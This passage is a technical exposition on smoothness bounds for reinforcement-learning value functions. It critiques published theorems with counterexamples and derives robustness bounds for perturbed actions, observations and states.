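Even a corrected theorem would apply only to the true Q-function for the discriminator's reward. Blondé and colleagues note this and expect the result to carry over better to the learned critic as its estimates improve. But a critic can be very accurate in value and still much too steep, as the earlier example of a small, fast sine wave showed.

A second caveat is that the gradient penalty acts only at sampled state-action pairs, so the reward may be steeper elsewhere. Theorem 6.3 requires the limit on the reward's slope to hold along every trajectory. Blondé and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and conclude "with high confidence" that the limit on Q's slope will not hold over the whole input space.

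They also measured how often the limit held in the states the agent visited. With the strongest penalty in that comparison, the discriminator's gradient norm was within its target for nearly all of the trained policy's actions. They take this as evidence that the theorem's main premise holds in practice. The evidence is relevant because the gradient of Q at a state-action pair depends only on the slopes along the trajectory that starts there. But a finite disturbance starts a different trajectory, and bounding its effect requires the slopes along all the trajectories in between. The measurement also doesn't cover A and B, which determine whether γ²C is below 1.

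The penalty limits the slope of the discriminator's output D, a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is −log(1 − D). If D has slope at most k, the reward's slope is at most k/(1 − D). This bound is close to k when D is near 0, 2k at D = 0.5 and 100k at D = 0.99. Blondé and colleagues argue that it stays finite in practice, because a new agent scores near 0 and a perfect imitator scores 0.5. For the alternative reward log D, the bound is k/D, which grows without limit as D approaches 0, where a new agent starts. They suggest this is why the alternative performed poorly in their tests.

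The assumption that f is differentiable is also a problem, because f is the environment, and a later section of the paper describes real environments, and practically all non-trivial simulated ones, as non-differentiable. The paper notes that ordinary neural networks are differentiable, or nearly so, but this covers only the reward and the policy.

### PURPLE, or multiplying the reward by a factor

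Blondé and colleagues also propose an extension called PURPLE, for "Pessimistic" Reward Preconditioning Enforcing Lipschitzness. It multiplies the reward at step t by a factor κ_t between 0 and 1. If every κ_t is at most κ and the factors do not depend on the present or past states and actions, their bound becomes κδ/√(1 − γ²C). They therefore call the resulting Q-function "provably more robust". The proof repeats the faulty sum, but correcting it gives a valid bound of κδ/(1 − γρ), which keeps the factor κ.

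However, a smaller slope in this sense does not make the agent more robust. If κ_t is the same at every step, the new Q-function is κ times the old one. Take the cart with locked brakes, positions between −1 and 1, and κ = 0.5. The slope falls from 100δ to 50δ, and the range of values falls from 200δ to 100δ, so a displacement of 0.01 still changes the value by 0.5% of the range. In any task, every action gap halves along with the slope. The best action in each state stays the same, and misreading the position by a given amount changes the agent's choice in the same cases as before. An error of fixed size in the critic's values can change the choice more easily, because the gaps are smaller. Smaller rewards may still change how training proceeds, and Blondé and colleagues compare the equivalent change in a generative adversarial network to a lower learning rate.

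Factors that vary over time do change the task. In one version, the factor for the reward k steps ahead is 1/√(C_t · C_{t+1} · … · C_{t+k−1}), where C_t is the value of C at step t. This cancels the growth in Theorem 6.2, and the stated infinite-horizon bound is δ/√(1 − γ²) for any dynamics and policy. The cart with locked brakes is a counterexample here too. It has C = 1, so every factor is 1 and the slope stays at 100δ, above the stated bound of 7.1δ. Replacing each C with ρ² and correcting the sum would give a bound of δ/(1 − γ).

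This version removes the dynamics from the bound by making the agent short-sighted. Each C_t uses the largest slopes over all states and actions, and the dynamics and policy stay fixed during an episode, so all the C_t are equal. The factor is then C^(−k/2), which is equivalent to replacing the discount factor γ with γ/√C. If √C = 6 and γ = 0.99, the discount factor becomes 0.165, and a reward two steps ahead counts for less than 3% of its size. Blondé and colleagues did not test this version experimentally.

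The version that Blondé and colleagues tested trains an extra network to predict the next state. It lowers the reward factor κ_t when the Frobenius norm of this network's Jacobian exceeds a threshold τ, so the agent receives less reward where the predicted dynamics are steep. They acknowledge that their theorems do not apply to this version because κ_t depends on the state and the action. By the product rule, the gradient of κr is κ∇r + r∇κ, and the second term can make the reward steeper. For example, a constant reward of 1 has zero slope, but if κ falls from 1 to 0.5 over one centimetre, the new reward has an average slope of magnitude 50 per metre over that distance.

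Blondé and colleagues tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with thresholds of 6 and 7. Returns were about the same as without PURPLE, and the agent made decisions where the predicted dynamics were less steep. This is evidence that an agent will avoid steep regions if it gets less reward there, and the evidence does not depend on the theorem about κ. They also list as drawbacks the extra network, the computationally demanding derivatives at every update, and the need to tune the threshold for each environment.

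The thresholds give a rough idea of the size of C. They were meant to penalise some decisions but not all, so norms around 6 or 7 were presumably common. With A = 6 and γ = 0.99, γ²C is at least 35, but the corollary requires it to be below 1. Theorem 6.3 still gives a number, but over only ten steps it exceeds nine million times δ. Part of this size comes from the Frobenius norm, which grows with the number of variables even when they all keep their values. With 11 state variables, as in Hopper, the norm is then √11 ≈ 3.3.

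### Memarian and colleagues: the right series with a narrow condition

Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, also study imitation, with the aim of making the agent robust to noisy observations. Their Theorem 1 is about the optimal Q-function and allows random dynamics. The reward depends only on the state and has slope at most L. The state has N variables, and a constant, written c here to keep it apart from the C above, limits how influence grows from step to step. For every state variable and every later reward, the effect of that variable now must be at most c times the average effect of the same variable one step later. The theorem then states

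‖∇_s Q∗‖ ≤ √N · L · (1 + γc + (γc)² + …),

which equals √N · L/(1 − γc) when γc < 1.

This proof adds up the absolute effects on each reward before squaring, so the series is in γc, not (γc)². For the cart with locked brakes, N = 1 and c = 1, and the bound of 100L is exact. With more variables, the factor √N loosens the bound, because the proof lets the reward have its full slope L in every variable at once.

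The condition can fail even in a simple system where Q∗ is smooth. Suppose a robot has position x and velocity v, with x′ = x + 0.1v and v′ = 0.5v, and its reward is its position. The current velocity affects the next step's reward by moving the robot, but the next step's velocity has no effect on that reward. The condition therefore requires 0.1 to be at most c times zero, which no c satisfies. Yet Q∗ is smooth, with a slope of about 102 at γ = 0.99. Memarian and colleagues show that Lipschitz dynamics are enough for the condition when there is one state variable, and write that the same argument extends to several. It does not extend to this example, so the theorem cannot be applied to a robot whose reward depends only on its position.

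The proof also has a gap. The condition applies when the agent can respond to a changed state immediately, but Q∗ keeps the first action fixed. Take s′ = s + a and r = −L|s|, with no limit on the action. The optimal agent chooses a = −s and reaches zero in one step, so the present state has no effect on later rewards. The condition therefore holds with c = 0, and the theorem bounds the slope by L. But Q∗(s, a) = −L|s| − γL|s + a|, whose slope in the state reaches 1.99L when γ = 0.99. Smoothing the kink in the reward does not remove the problem. The closed-loop lemma of Gelada and colleagues has the same flaw, and one more Bellman update corrects both results.

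Memarian and colleagues expect a smooth Q∗ to lead to a smooth policy, which is what matters when observations are noisy, but the theorem does not prove that it does. For example, passing an obstacle on the left or the right may be equally good for a robot. A tiny shift in its observations can then reverse the best action while Q∗ barely changes.

### Gao and colleagues: the missing effect of the next state

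Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, train agents from a fixed dataset, without further contact with the environment. When the data mixed expert and poor behaviour, they found that the critic's slope in the action could explode. Their remedy is a penalty on action slopes above 1, and Theorem 4.1 is meant to show that a steep slope is unreasonable. L_r is the largest slope of the reward in the action. L_{π,T} is the largest change in the next action per unit of change in the present action, and it must be below 1. With N action variables, the theorem states

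‖∇_a Q^π‖ ≤ √N · L_r / (1 − γL_{π,T}).

The proof in Gao and colleagues' Appendix B has the same structure as Memarian and colleagues' proof, with actions in place of states. Memarian and colleagues assume the inequality that links one step to the next, whereas Gao and colleagues try to derive it in Proposition B.1. They multiply the effect of the present action on the next action by the effect of the next action on later rewards. The proof omits the present action's effect on the next state, which affects rewards directly.

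Suppose a robot on a line has s′ = s + a and r = s, and its policy always outputs zero. The reward does not depend directly on the action, so L_r = 0. The next action is always zero, so L_{π,T} = 0. The theorem then gives a slope of zero, but a first move of one metre to the right raises every later reward by 1. The true function is Q = s + γ(s + a)/(1 − γ), whose slope in the action is γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99.

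The theorem can fail even when the reward depends only on the action. Suppose the dynamics are the same, but the reward is r = L·a and the policy outputs 0.005s. One extra unit of action raises the next action by 0.005, so the theorem gives about 1.005L. But the extra unit also remains in the state and raises all later actions, so the true slope is 1.98L. For a single action variable, the theorem is correct if both the reward and the next state depend only on the action. Few control tasks meet this condition, since a robot's next position nearly always depends on its present one.

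The previous section's one-update bound includes the missing effect. Applied to the action alone, the bound is L_r + γ·L_f·L_V, where L_f is the slope of the next state in the action and L_V is the slope of V^π. For the robot on the line, this gives 0 + 0.99 · 1 · 100 = 99, which is exact. L_V depends on how the reward varies with the state, which Theorem 4.1 does not include.

Gao and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about the learned Q-function, but the proof uses the expected return and does not involve the network. The proof also does not justify setting the penalty's threshold at 1. A perfect critic for the robot on the line has an action slope of 99, so its penalty before weighting would be (99 − 1)² = 9,604 at every sample. Dividing all rewards by 100 would reduce the slope to 0.99 and the penalty to zero without changing the task.

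## Systems that defeat the bound, and how randomness restores one

The corrected bounds require that differences between runs grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them (γρ below 1). When this condition fails, the true slope may still be small, as it was for the steered cart. But it can also be infinite, even when the reward and dynamics are smooth. If the dynamics are random enough, another bound on the slope holds for any value of γρ.

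### An infinitely steep value function in a smooth system

Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example with a single action, so the policy plays no part. The state x lies between 0 and 1 and doubles at every step until it reaches 1, which gives f(x) = min(2x, 1). For any α between 0 and 1, they set the discount factor to γ = 2^(−α) and the reward to

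r(x) = x^α − γ·f(x)^α.

This reward is 0 up to x = 1/2 and then rises to 1 − γ at x = 1. By construction, V(x) = x^α satisfies the Bellman equation. The slope of V, αx^(α−1), grows without limit as x approaches 0, even though the dynamics have Lipschitz constant 2 and the reward is also Lipschitz.

At γ = 0.99, α is about 0.0145 and the slope of the reward never exceeds 0.029, yet the value rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.82 at x = 0.000001. From x = 0.000001, 20 doublings bring the state to 1, where the agent earns 0.01 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1. The 20-step delay multiplies this total by 0.99²⁰, which gives 0.82. From exactly 0, the state never moves and the agent never earns anything. Starting at 10⁻¹² adds only 20 more steps, so the value there is still 0.67.

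No global bound exists, but only because of how the function behaves near one point. At x = 0.1 the slope is only 0.14, and it keeps falling as x increases, so a local bound for states above 0.1 would be small.

*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) tests the formula of Rachelson and Lagoudakis on a similar system. The state lies between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by 1.15 and clips it to that range, and the reward equals the state. At γ = 0.75, the formula gives 7.27, which is exactly the true slope at 0. At γ = 0.9, the discount times the growth per step is 0.9 · 1.15 = 1.035, which is greater than 1, and the slope at 0 is infinite. So a theorem that uses only these constants cannot drop the condition that this product be less than 1.

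In both examples, the agent has no choice to make, so even the optimal Q-function is too steep. In other systems, the policy causes the steepness. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example in which the next state is the action, clipped to between −1 and 1, the cost is |s|, and the policy is a = θs. If θ is above 1/γ, the policy pushes the state away from 0 so fast that its value function has infinite slope at 0. In the same environment, the policy that always outputs 0 has the value function |s|, with slope 1.

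### Hölder continuity

These value functions are still continuous, and a weaker version of the Lipschitz condition describes how continuous they are. A function g is Hölder continuous with exponent α, between 0 and 1, if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ C · d(x, y)^α

for some constant C. With α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller exponent permits an infinite slope, such as that of √x at 0, but still rules out jumps.

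Maran and colleagues prove that if the reward, the transitions and the policy are Lipschitz, and the states and actions lie in bounded sets, then Q^π is always Hölder continuous. Any exponent works that is below 1 and below

ln(1/γ) / ln(L_P(1 + L_π)),

provided the denominator is positive. The proof repeats the earlier recursion with distances raised to the power α. If one step stretches a distance by at most a factor L, it stretches the α-th power of that distance by at most L^α. For a small enough α, γL^α is below 1 and the geometric series converges. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) has a matching theorem for V∗ and Q∗.

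Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, derive the same exponent differently, for a fixed policy whose closed loop has Lipschitz constant L. Two runs that start a distance d apart are at most Lᵗ·d apart after t steps, and never further apart than the diameter D of the state space. The first limit is tighter until t = ln(D/d)/ln L, and the second is tighter after that. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of a reward to (d/D)^α, with α = ln(1/γ)/ln L, which gives the exponent. If γL is below 1, the value function is Lipschitz. If γL equals 1, every exponent below 1 works. Harder and Peitz also construct a continuous-time system with a linear reward for which their bound is exact.

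At common discount factors, the exponent is so small that the guarantee has little practical use. In the doubling example with γ = 0.99, the exponent is 0.0145, so halving the bound would require shrinking the disturbance by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁰. With Harder and Peitz's general constant, the bound is 2.9·d^0.0145, which exceeds the whole range of values unless d is below about 10⁻³².

Loose constants also make the formula's result loose. The steered cart has a Lipschitz Q-function, but the constants of Rachelson and Lagoudakis give it an exponent of only 0.033.

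Maran and colleagues needed the result for imitation learning. If an imitator's actions differ from the expert's by ε (root mean square), the loss in return is at most of order ε^α. They show that no larger exponent holds in general. When α is small, the bound is weak even for a very accurate imitator.

### Chaotic dynamics

In the doubling example, nearby runs separate only until they reach 1, where they meet again. In a chaotic system, nearby runs keep separating from almost every starting point while the bounded state space keeps folding them back together, so the value function can be rough everywhere.

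Harder and Peitz cite a 1983 theorem by Yamaguti and Hata about the logistic map, x′ = 4x(1 − x). With reward x and any γ of at least 1/2, the value function has no derivative at any point. Substituting x = sin²(πu) shows why. Each step of the map then doubles u, so the value is the sum of the waves γⁿ·sin²(2ⁿπu). Each wave has γ times the height of the previous one and twice its frequency, so its steepest slope is 2γ times as large. When 2γ is at least 1, the steepest slopes don't shrink from one wave to the next. Smooth dynamics and a smooth reward, here a quadratic polynomial and a straight line, therefore don't guarantee a smooth value function.

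Wang and colleagues generalise this using the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which a small difference grows. After t steps, the difference is about e^(λt) times its original size. They prove that if λ exceeds −ln γ, the value function is Hölder continuous with exponent (−ln γ)/λ. At γ = 0.99, λ exceeds this threshold when differences grow by more than about 1% per step.

The Lyapunov exponent λ is an average over many steps, whereas ρ is the worst case for one step. λ is therefore negative for the earlier two-variable system, which could stretch a difference in one step but shrank every difference over ten. Wang and colleagues note that the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state when λ is below −ln γ. They print a constant proportional to 1/(1 − (λ + ln γ)), which is too small because the series sums to 1/(1 − γe^λ), though both expressions are finite under this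 condition. At λ = 0 and γ = 0.99, the printed factor is 0.99 and the correct one is 100.

The paper calls its main theorem a non-smoothness result, but a Hölder exponent below 1 only limits how rough a function can be. For example, the paper acknowledges that a constant cost gives a flat value function in any system, however chaotic. The evidence that such roughness occurs comes from examples and experiments.

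The experiments measured how the return changes with the policy network's weights, and the theory gives the same exponent for this case. Wang and colleagues sampled weights around a randomly chosen policy and measured how fast the variance of the return fell as the samples moved closer together. At γ = 0.9, they found an exponent of about 0.99 for an inverted pendulum, which is consistent with a Lipschitz function. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the exponent was about 0.43. On Hopper, the return along a line through weight space was nearly straight at γ = 0.8, began to roughen at 0.9 and was jagged at 0.99. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) shows similar landscapes for several MuJoCo robots.

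These measurements have two limitations. First, Wang and colleagues cut each return off after 1,000 steps. A finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, so the exponent of 0.43 describes only the scales they sampled, not the limit of ever smaller changes. Second, they drew the Hopper policy's weights with a standard deviation of 10, which tends to produce policies whose actions change abruptly with the state, so a trained policy could be much less chaotic.

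### Contacts and impacts

The Hölder results still assume Lipschitz dynamics, which walking robots lack at the moment of contact. In a simulator with rigid contact, a foot falling at 2 metres per second has a velocity after one time step of 0 if it has landed and −2 if it has not. Two starting heights a micrometre apart can lead to these two outcomes, so the dynamics are not even Hölder continuous.

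A simulator that models the floor as a stiff spring replaces the jump with a ramp. If the velocity changes by 2 metres per second over one millimetre of height, the dynamics have a slope of 2,000 in these units. The Lipschitz constant is finite again, but at γ = 0.99 it gives a Hölder exponent of only 0.0013.

How much of the jump reaches the value function depends on what happens next. If one robot's foot lands a time step later than the other's and both then walk on identically, their returns differ by roughly one time step's reward. But suppose one robot's foot just clears a kerb and the other's just catches it, so that the first walks on and the second falls and stays down. If the reward is the height of the torso, scaled to be 1 when standing and 0 when lying, the first robot's value is near 100 and the second's is near 0 at γ = 0.99. The dynamics alone cause this jump, because the reward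 is smooth, unlike in the earlier painted-line example.

Hopper repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ground, so its jagged returns may reflect jumps at contact as well as the exponential separation that Wang and colleagues analyse. Their experiment does not separate the two effects.

### A bound from total variation

All the bounds so far come from comparing two runs over many steps. With random dynamics, comparing a single step can be enough, because two different starting points may lead to exactly the same next state. Let L_TV be the Lipschitz constant of the transitions in total variation distance, and let all rewards lie between R_min and R_max. Suppose the state-action pair moves by a distance d.

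1. The immediate reward changes by at most L_r·d.
2. The two distributions of next states are at most L_TV·d apart in total variation. We can therefore draw one state from each in such a way that the two coincide with probability at least 1 − L_TV·d.
3. If the next states coincide, so do their values. If they don't, the values differ by at most the whole range of V, which is (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ).

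The slope of Q is therefore at most

L_r + γ · L_TV · (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ).

The bound does not depend on the slope of V, so it needs no recursion and no condition on γρ. It holds for Q∗ and for the Q^π of any policy, even a discontinuous one. It does not cover V^π, which can still jump wherever the policy does. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (2023) proves the inequality for costs, with the action held fixed.

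*Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* uses the same idea to prove a finite-horizon bound of L_r + 2H·L_TV. The proof multiplies the largest possible value, H, by twice the total variation distance, but the factor of 2 is avoidable because only the range of V matters. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H − 1 steps left after the current one, the argument above gives L_r + (H − 1)·L_TV. At H = 100, this equals the discounted bound at γ = 0.99, since γ/(1 − γ) is also 99.

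Suppose the next state is g(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and g has Lipschitz constant 2. Two Gaussians with this standard deviation whose means are m apart have a total variation distance of at most m/(σ√(2π)), so L_TV = 2/(σ√(2π)). For σ = 0.1, this is 7.98. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is L_r + 99 · 7.98 ≈ L_r + 790. The earlier bounds don't apply because the dynamics may double a difference at every step, but this bound includes the factor of 2 only once.

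| Noise σ | Bound on the slope, without L_r | Vacuous for distances above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 790 | 0.127 |
| 0.01 | 7,900 | 0.0127 |
| 0.001 | 79,000 | 0.00127 |

The bound is proportional to 1/σ, so it grows without limit as the noise vanishes. Because the values range from 0 to 100, the bound is informative only for displacements that move the mean of the next state by less than about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, whatever the noise level. It is therefore suited to disturbances comparable to the randomness already in the system.

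For stable systems, the earlier route gives a much tighter bound. If we add noise with σ = 0.1 to the steered cart's next state and clip the result to between −1 and 1, the slope in the state is still at most 6.62, because the noise and the clipping cannot push two runs further apart. The total variation bound is about 356, because it treats any two distinct next states as the best and worst in the whole space.

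### Where the noise has to enter

Noise helps only if it blurs the difference between the two starting points. In the example of the foot and the kerb, if the noise comes after the impact and changes the robot's velocity by 0.1 metres per second, a robot that has tripped and one that has not are still far apart, and the total variation distance between their state distributions stays close to 1. If the noise instead affects the height of the foot before it reaches the kerb, the probability of tripping changes gradually with the intended height, and so does the expected value.

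Harder and Peitz prove a result of this second kind. At each step they add Gaussian noise to the state and then apply the dynamics Φ, so the next state is Φ(x + ξ). If the reward r is bounded and differentiable, the resulting value function w is differentiable and its gradient is

∇w(x) = ∇r(x) + (γ/σ²) · E[ w(Φ(x + ξ)) · ξ ].

The formula doesn't contain the derivative of Φ, because the proof differentiates the density of the noise instead, so it holds even for discontinuous dynamics. The second term has a factor of 1/σ², but ξ is of size σ, and the term is at most γ/(σ√(2π)) times the range of w. This is the total variation bound with a dynamics slope of 1, whatever the actual slope of Φ. Harder and Peitz use the logistic map with γ = 0.8 and σ = 0.01 as an example. For these values, the bound is about 161, whereas the noiseless value function has no derivative anywhere.

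The noise also has to affect every direction of the state space. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) assumes this for continuous-time systems because it guarantees that later states have a smooth Gaussian density. Many robot models do not satisfy the corresponding condition over one time step. If only the motor torques are noisy, the noise changes the next velocity, but the current position and velocity determine the next position exactly. L_TV is then infinite, as it is for most deterministic systems.

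Noise in the executed action still smooths the effect of the intended action. Maran and colleagues analyse an expert and an imitator whose actions both receive random noise before execution. If the noise is Gaussian, averaging Q over it gives a function whose slope in the intended action is at most Q_max/σ, where Q_max is the largest absolute value of Q. With Q_max = 100 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 1,000. If the values lie between 0 and 100, using their range and the exact Gaussian constant lowers it to 399. The slope bound holds however irregular the environment and policy are, and it makes the bound on the imitator's loss proportional to ε instead of ε^α.

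This guarantee compares the imitator with a noisy expert, which may perform worse than the original. To test how much the noise hurts performance, Maran and colleagues trained experts with three algorithms on three simulated tasks (a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker) and added increasing noise to their actions. In at least seven of the nine cases, returns did not drop significantly even when the standard deviation of the noise came close to the largest allowed action.

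Noise in the environment changes the true Q-function. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to the next state in the doubling example and clip the result to between 0 and 1. A state at exactly 0 soon moves slightly above 0 and then doubles until it reaches 1, so its value rises from 0 to nearly 0.9. The slope is finite because a state at 0 no longer stays there. Adding noise only to the input of a trained critic smooths the network but leaves the true Q-function unchanged.

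### Planning against a Wasserstein ball

Wang and Blanchet replace the noise with an adversary. At every step, the adversary may replace the nominal distribution of the next state with any other in a Wasserstein ball of radius δ around it (δ here is not the slope of the reward). The robust value V_δ(x) is the best return that the agent can guarantee against such changes.

Their Theorem 1 assumes non-negative rewards that are Lipschitz in the present state, transitions with a finite Wasserstein constant L_P, and limits on how fast rewards can grow in an unbounded space. For every δ above 0, the robust value is then locally Lipschitz, with a constant of order 1/δ. There is no condition on γL_P. When rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the distance is the ordinary Wasserstein distance used so far, the proof gives a slope of at most

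L_r + L_P · R_max / ((1 − γ)δ).

The proof compares two balls. Moving the starting state by d moves the centre of the ball by at most L_P·d, so a ball of radius δ around the old centre fits inside a ball of radius δ + L_P·d around the new one. The proof must then show that enlarging the radius slightly, from δ to δ + e, cannot make the worst case much worse. Wang and Blanchet use a duality theorem for this, but a simpler argument works for the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Any distribution in the larger ball can be mixed with the nominal distribution, with weight e/(δ + e) on the nominal one. The mixture lies within δ of the centre, and its expected value exceeds that of the original distribution by at most e/δ times the largest possible value. As with total variation, this bound depends on the size of the value function rather than its slope, so it does not compound.

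In the doubling example, the adversary's best strategy is to hold the state near 0. From any x up to δ, the adversary can move the next state from 2x back to x, and can repeat this forever. The robust value is therefore 0 up to x = δ. Above δ, the adversary can pull the next state back to δ only with probability δ/(2x − δ), as long as 2x is below 1. This probability falls gradually as x grows, so the robust value rises gradually. Solving the robust Bellman equation at γ = 0.99 gives these results:

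| Radius δ | Robust value at x = 1 | Steepest slope | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.89 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 820 | 2,000 |
| 0 (no adversary) | 1 | infinite | none |

At δ = 0.001, the bound is within a factor of 2.5 of the true slope, so the true slope also grows on the order of 1/δ. At δ = 0.1, the function is very smooth, but the guaranteed return from the best state is a twelfth of its ordinary value.

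An adversary constrained by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, does not have this effect. KL divergence is infinite if the adversary's distribution allows an outcome that the nominal one rules out. Deterministic dynamics allow only one outcome, so a KL ball of any finite radius contains only the nominal distribution, as Wang and Blanchet point out. The value function in the example therefore remains x^α.

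Letting an adversary move every next state by at most δ, as Chen and colleagues do, does not smooth the value function either. The adversary's best strategy is to subtract δ at every step, so the state follows x′ = 2x − δ until it reaches 1/2. The distance from x = δ still doubles at each step, so the infinite slope only moves from 0 to δ. The Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance, so the adversary can also make a large move with a small probability, and this option smooths the value function.

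Wang and Blanchet extend the result to an adversary who changes the distribution of the noise that drives the system. Their simplest sufficient condition is that a change in the noise can always offset a change in the state, and that the size of the noise change is proportional to the size of the state change. Noise added to every state variable satisfies this condition, but noise in the motor torques alone generally does not.

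The theorem is about V_δ and implies nothing about the slope of the ordinary value function. The two can be far apart even for a tiny radius. In the doubling example with δ = 0.001, the ordinary value at x = 0.001 is 0.90 and the robust value is 0. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision* *Problems*, do prove that the gap is at most proportional to the radius. If the nominal dynamics are the true ones, it is at most

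L_r · δ · (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)).

But Wang and Blanchet assume that L_P is below 1/γ, in which case the ordinary value function is Lipschitz anyway. Their theorem therefore does not apply to the systems where the adversary is needed to restore a finite slope. Their bound would also be relevant only to a critic trained on the robust Bellman equation, because a critic trained on ordinary temporal-difference targets approximates the ordinary Q-function.

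## What a bound guarantees when actions, observations or states are perturbed

A single disturbance reduces the expected return by at most its size times the bound on the slope of the true Q-function. But a worn linkage or a badly calibrated sensor causes a disturbance at every step, and each one changes the states in which later ones occur. The performance difference lemma expresses the total loss in return as a discounted sum of single-step losses.

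### The performance difference lemma

Let π be the intended policy and π′ the agent's actual behaviour under disturbance. The lemma comes from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002):

V^π(s₀) − V^π′(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( V^π(s_t) − Q^π(s_t, a_t) ) ].

The sum is over all steps t, and the expectation is over trajectories in which π′ picks the actions. The term V^π(s_t) − Q^π(s_t, a_t) is the expected return lost if the agent deviates from π once, by taking a_t at step t, and follows π afterwards.

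*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. By the Bellman equation, Q^π(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}), so each term in the sum equals, on average, γᵗV^π(s_t) − γᵗ⁺¹V^π(s_{t+1}) − γᵗr_t. When we add the terms, every V^π except the first cancels, which leaves V^π(s₀) minus the discounted rewards that π′ earns.

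Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove the finite-horizon version by changing policies one step at a time. They compare two agents that start with one policy and switch to the other, with the second switching one step later. The agents follow different policies at only one step, so the difference between their returns is the effect of that one deviation.

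The lemma also holds if π′ depends on time or past states, so it covers an adversary that plans ahead. But the lemma evaluates Q^π in the states that the disturbed agent visits, so slopes measured only during normal operation are not enough.

### Perturbed actions

Suppose the policy commands π(s) and the motors deliver π(s) + δ, where δ has length at most ε. If Q^π has slope at most L_a in the action, each deviation costs at most L_a·ε. One disturbed step therefore costs at most L_a·ε, and disturbing every step costs at most

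L_a·ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = L_a·ε/(1 − γ).

Over H steps the sum is L_a·ε(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), or H·L_a·ε without discounting. With a finite horizon, Q^π depends on how many steps are left, so the bound L_a must hold for every number of remaining steps.

The robot on a line from an earlier section loses exactly as much as the infinite-horizon bound allows. It has s′ = s + a, r = s and a policy that always outputs zero, so L_a = 99 at γ = 0.99 and the bound is 9,900ε. If every action is ε too low, the robot is tε behind after t steps, and its total discounted loss is 9,900ε. The bound holds even though the errors accumulate in the robot's position, because L_a already includes each error's effect on all later rewards.

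### Perturbed observations

If the sensor reports s + δ, the agent takes π(s + δ) in the real state s. A policy with Lipschitz constant L_π then changes its action by at most L_π·ε. The bounds for perturbed actions apply with L_π·ε in place of ε, so one false reading costs at most L_a·L_π·ε and a false reading at every step costs at most

L_a·L_π·ε/(1 − γ).

Over H steps the factor 1/(1 − γ) again becomes (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), or H without discounting.

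With L_a = 5, L_π = 2, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the infinite-horizon bound on lost value is 10 out of a possible 100, equivalent to losing 0.1 of reward at every step. Over 100 steps, the bound is 6.3 out of a possible 63. If ε rises to 0.1, the infinite-horizon bound reaches 100 and no longer guarantees anything.

The slope of Q in the state does not appear in the bound, because a false reading does not move the robot. An earlier attack on trained agents searched for a harmful false reading ŝ by following the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), as if the robot were really at ŝ. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) held the real state s fixed and used Q(s, π(ŝ)) instead. They found the corrected attack more successful.

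### Disturbed states

A single push that moves the state by up to ε costs at most L_V·ε, where L_V is the slope of V^π. For a push after every step, a similar cancellation gives the total. With deterministic dynamics f, the Bellman equation gives each reward as

r_t = V^π(s_t) − γV^π(f(s_t, π(s_t))).

Without pushes, f(s_t, π(s_t)) is the next state, and the values cancel as before. With pushes, the next state is f(s_t, π(s_t)) + δ, so each step leaves a difference of at most γᵗ⁺¹·L_V·ε. The total is at most

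γL_V·ε/(1 − γ).

Over H steps, the bound on the change in return is L_V·ε(γ − γ^H)/(1 − γ), or (H − 1)·L_V·ε without discounting, because a push to the state after the last action does not affect the return. If only the Q-function's slopes are known, we can use L_V ≤ L_s + L_a·L_π, where L_s and L_a are the slopes of Q^π in the state and the action, and L_π is the slope of the policy.

The table shows the bounds for the steered cart, with s′ = 0.9s + 0.1a, μ(s) = −0.5s, r = −|s| and γ = 0.99. The true slopes are L_a = 0.62 for Q in the action and L_V = 6.31 for V in the state.

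| What changes by up to ε | Cost of one disturbance | Cost at every step | Steered cart, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | L_a·ε | L_a·ε/(1 − γ) | 62ε |
| Observation | L_a·L_π·ε | L_a·L_π·ε/(1 − γ) | 31ε |
| State | L_V·ε | γL_V·ε/(1 − γ) | 625ε |

If the cart starts at its target and the same disturbance recurs at every step, its losses exactly equal all three figures. Any looseness in the final guarantee for this system therefore comes from the slope bounds. With the bound of 16.8 on L_V from Dann and colleagues' formula, the last figure would be about 1,660ε.

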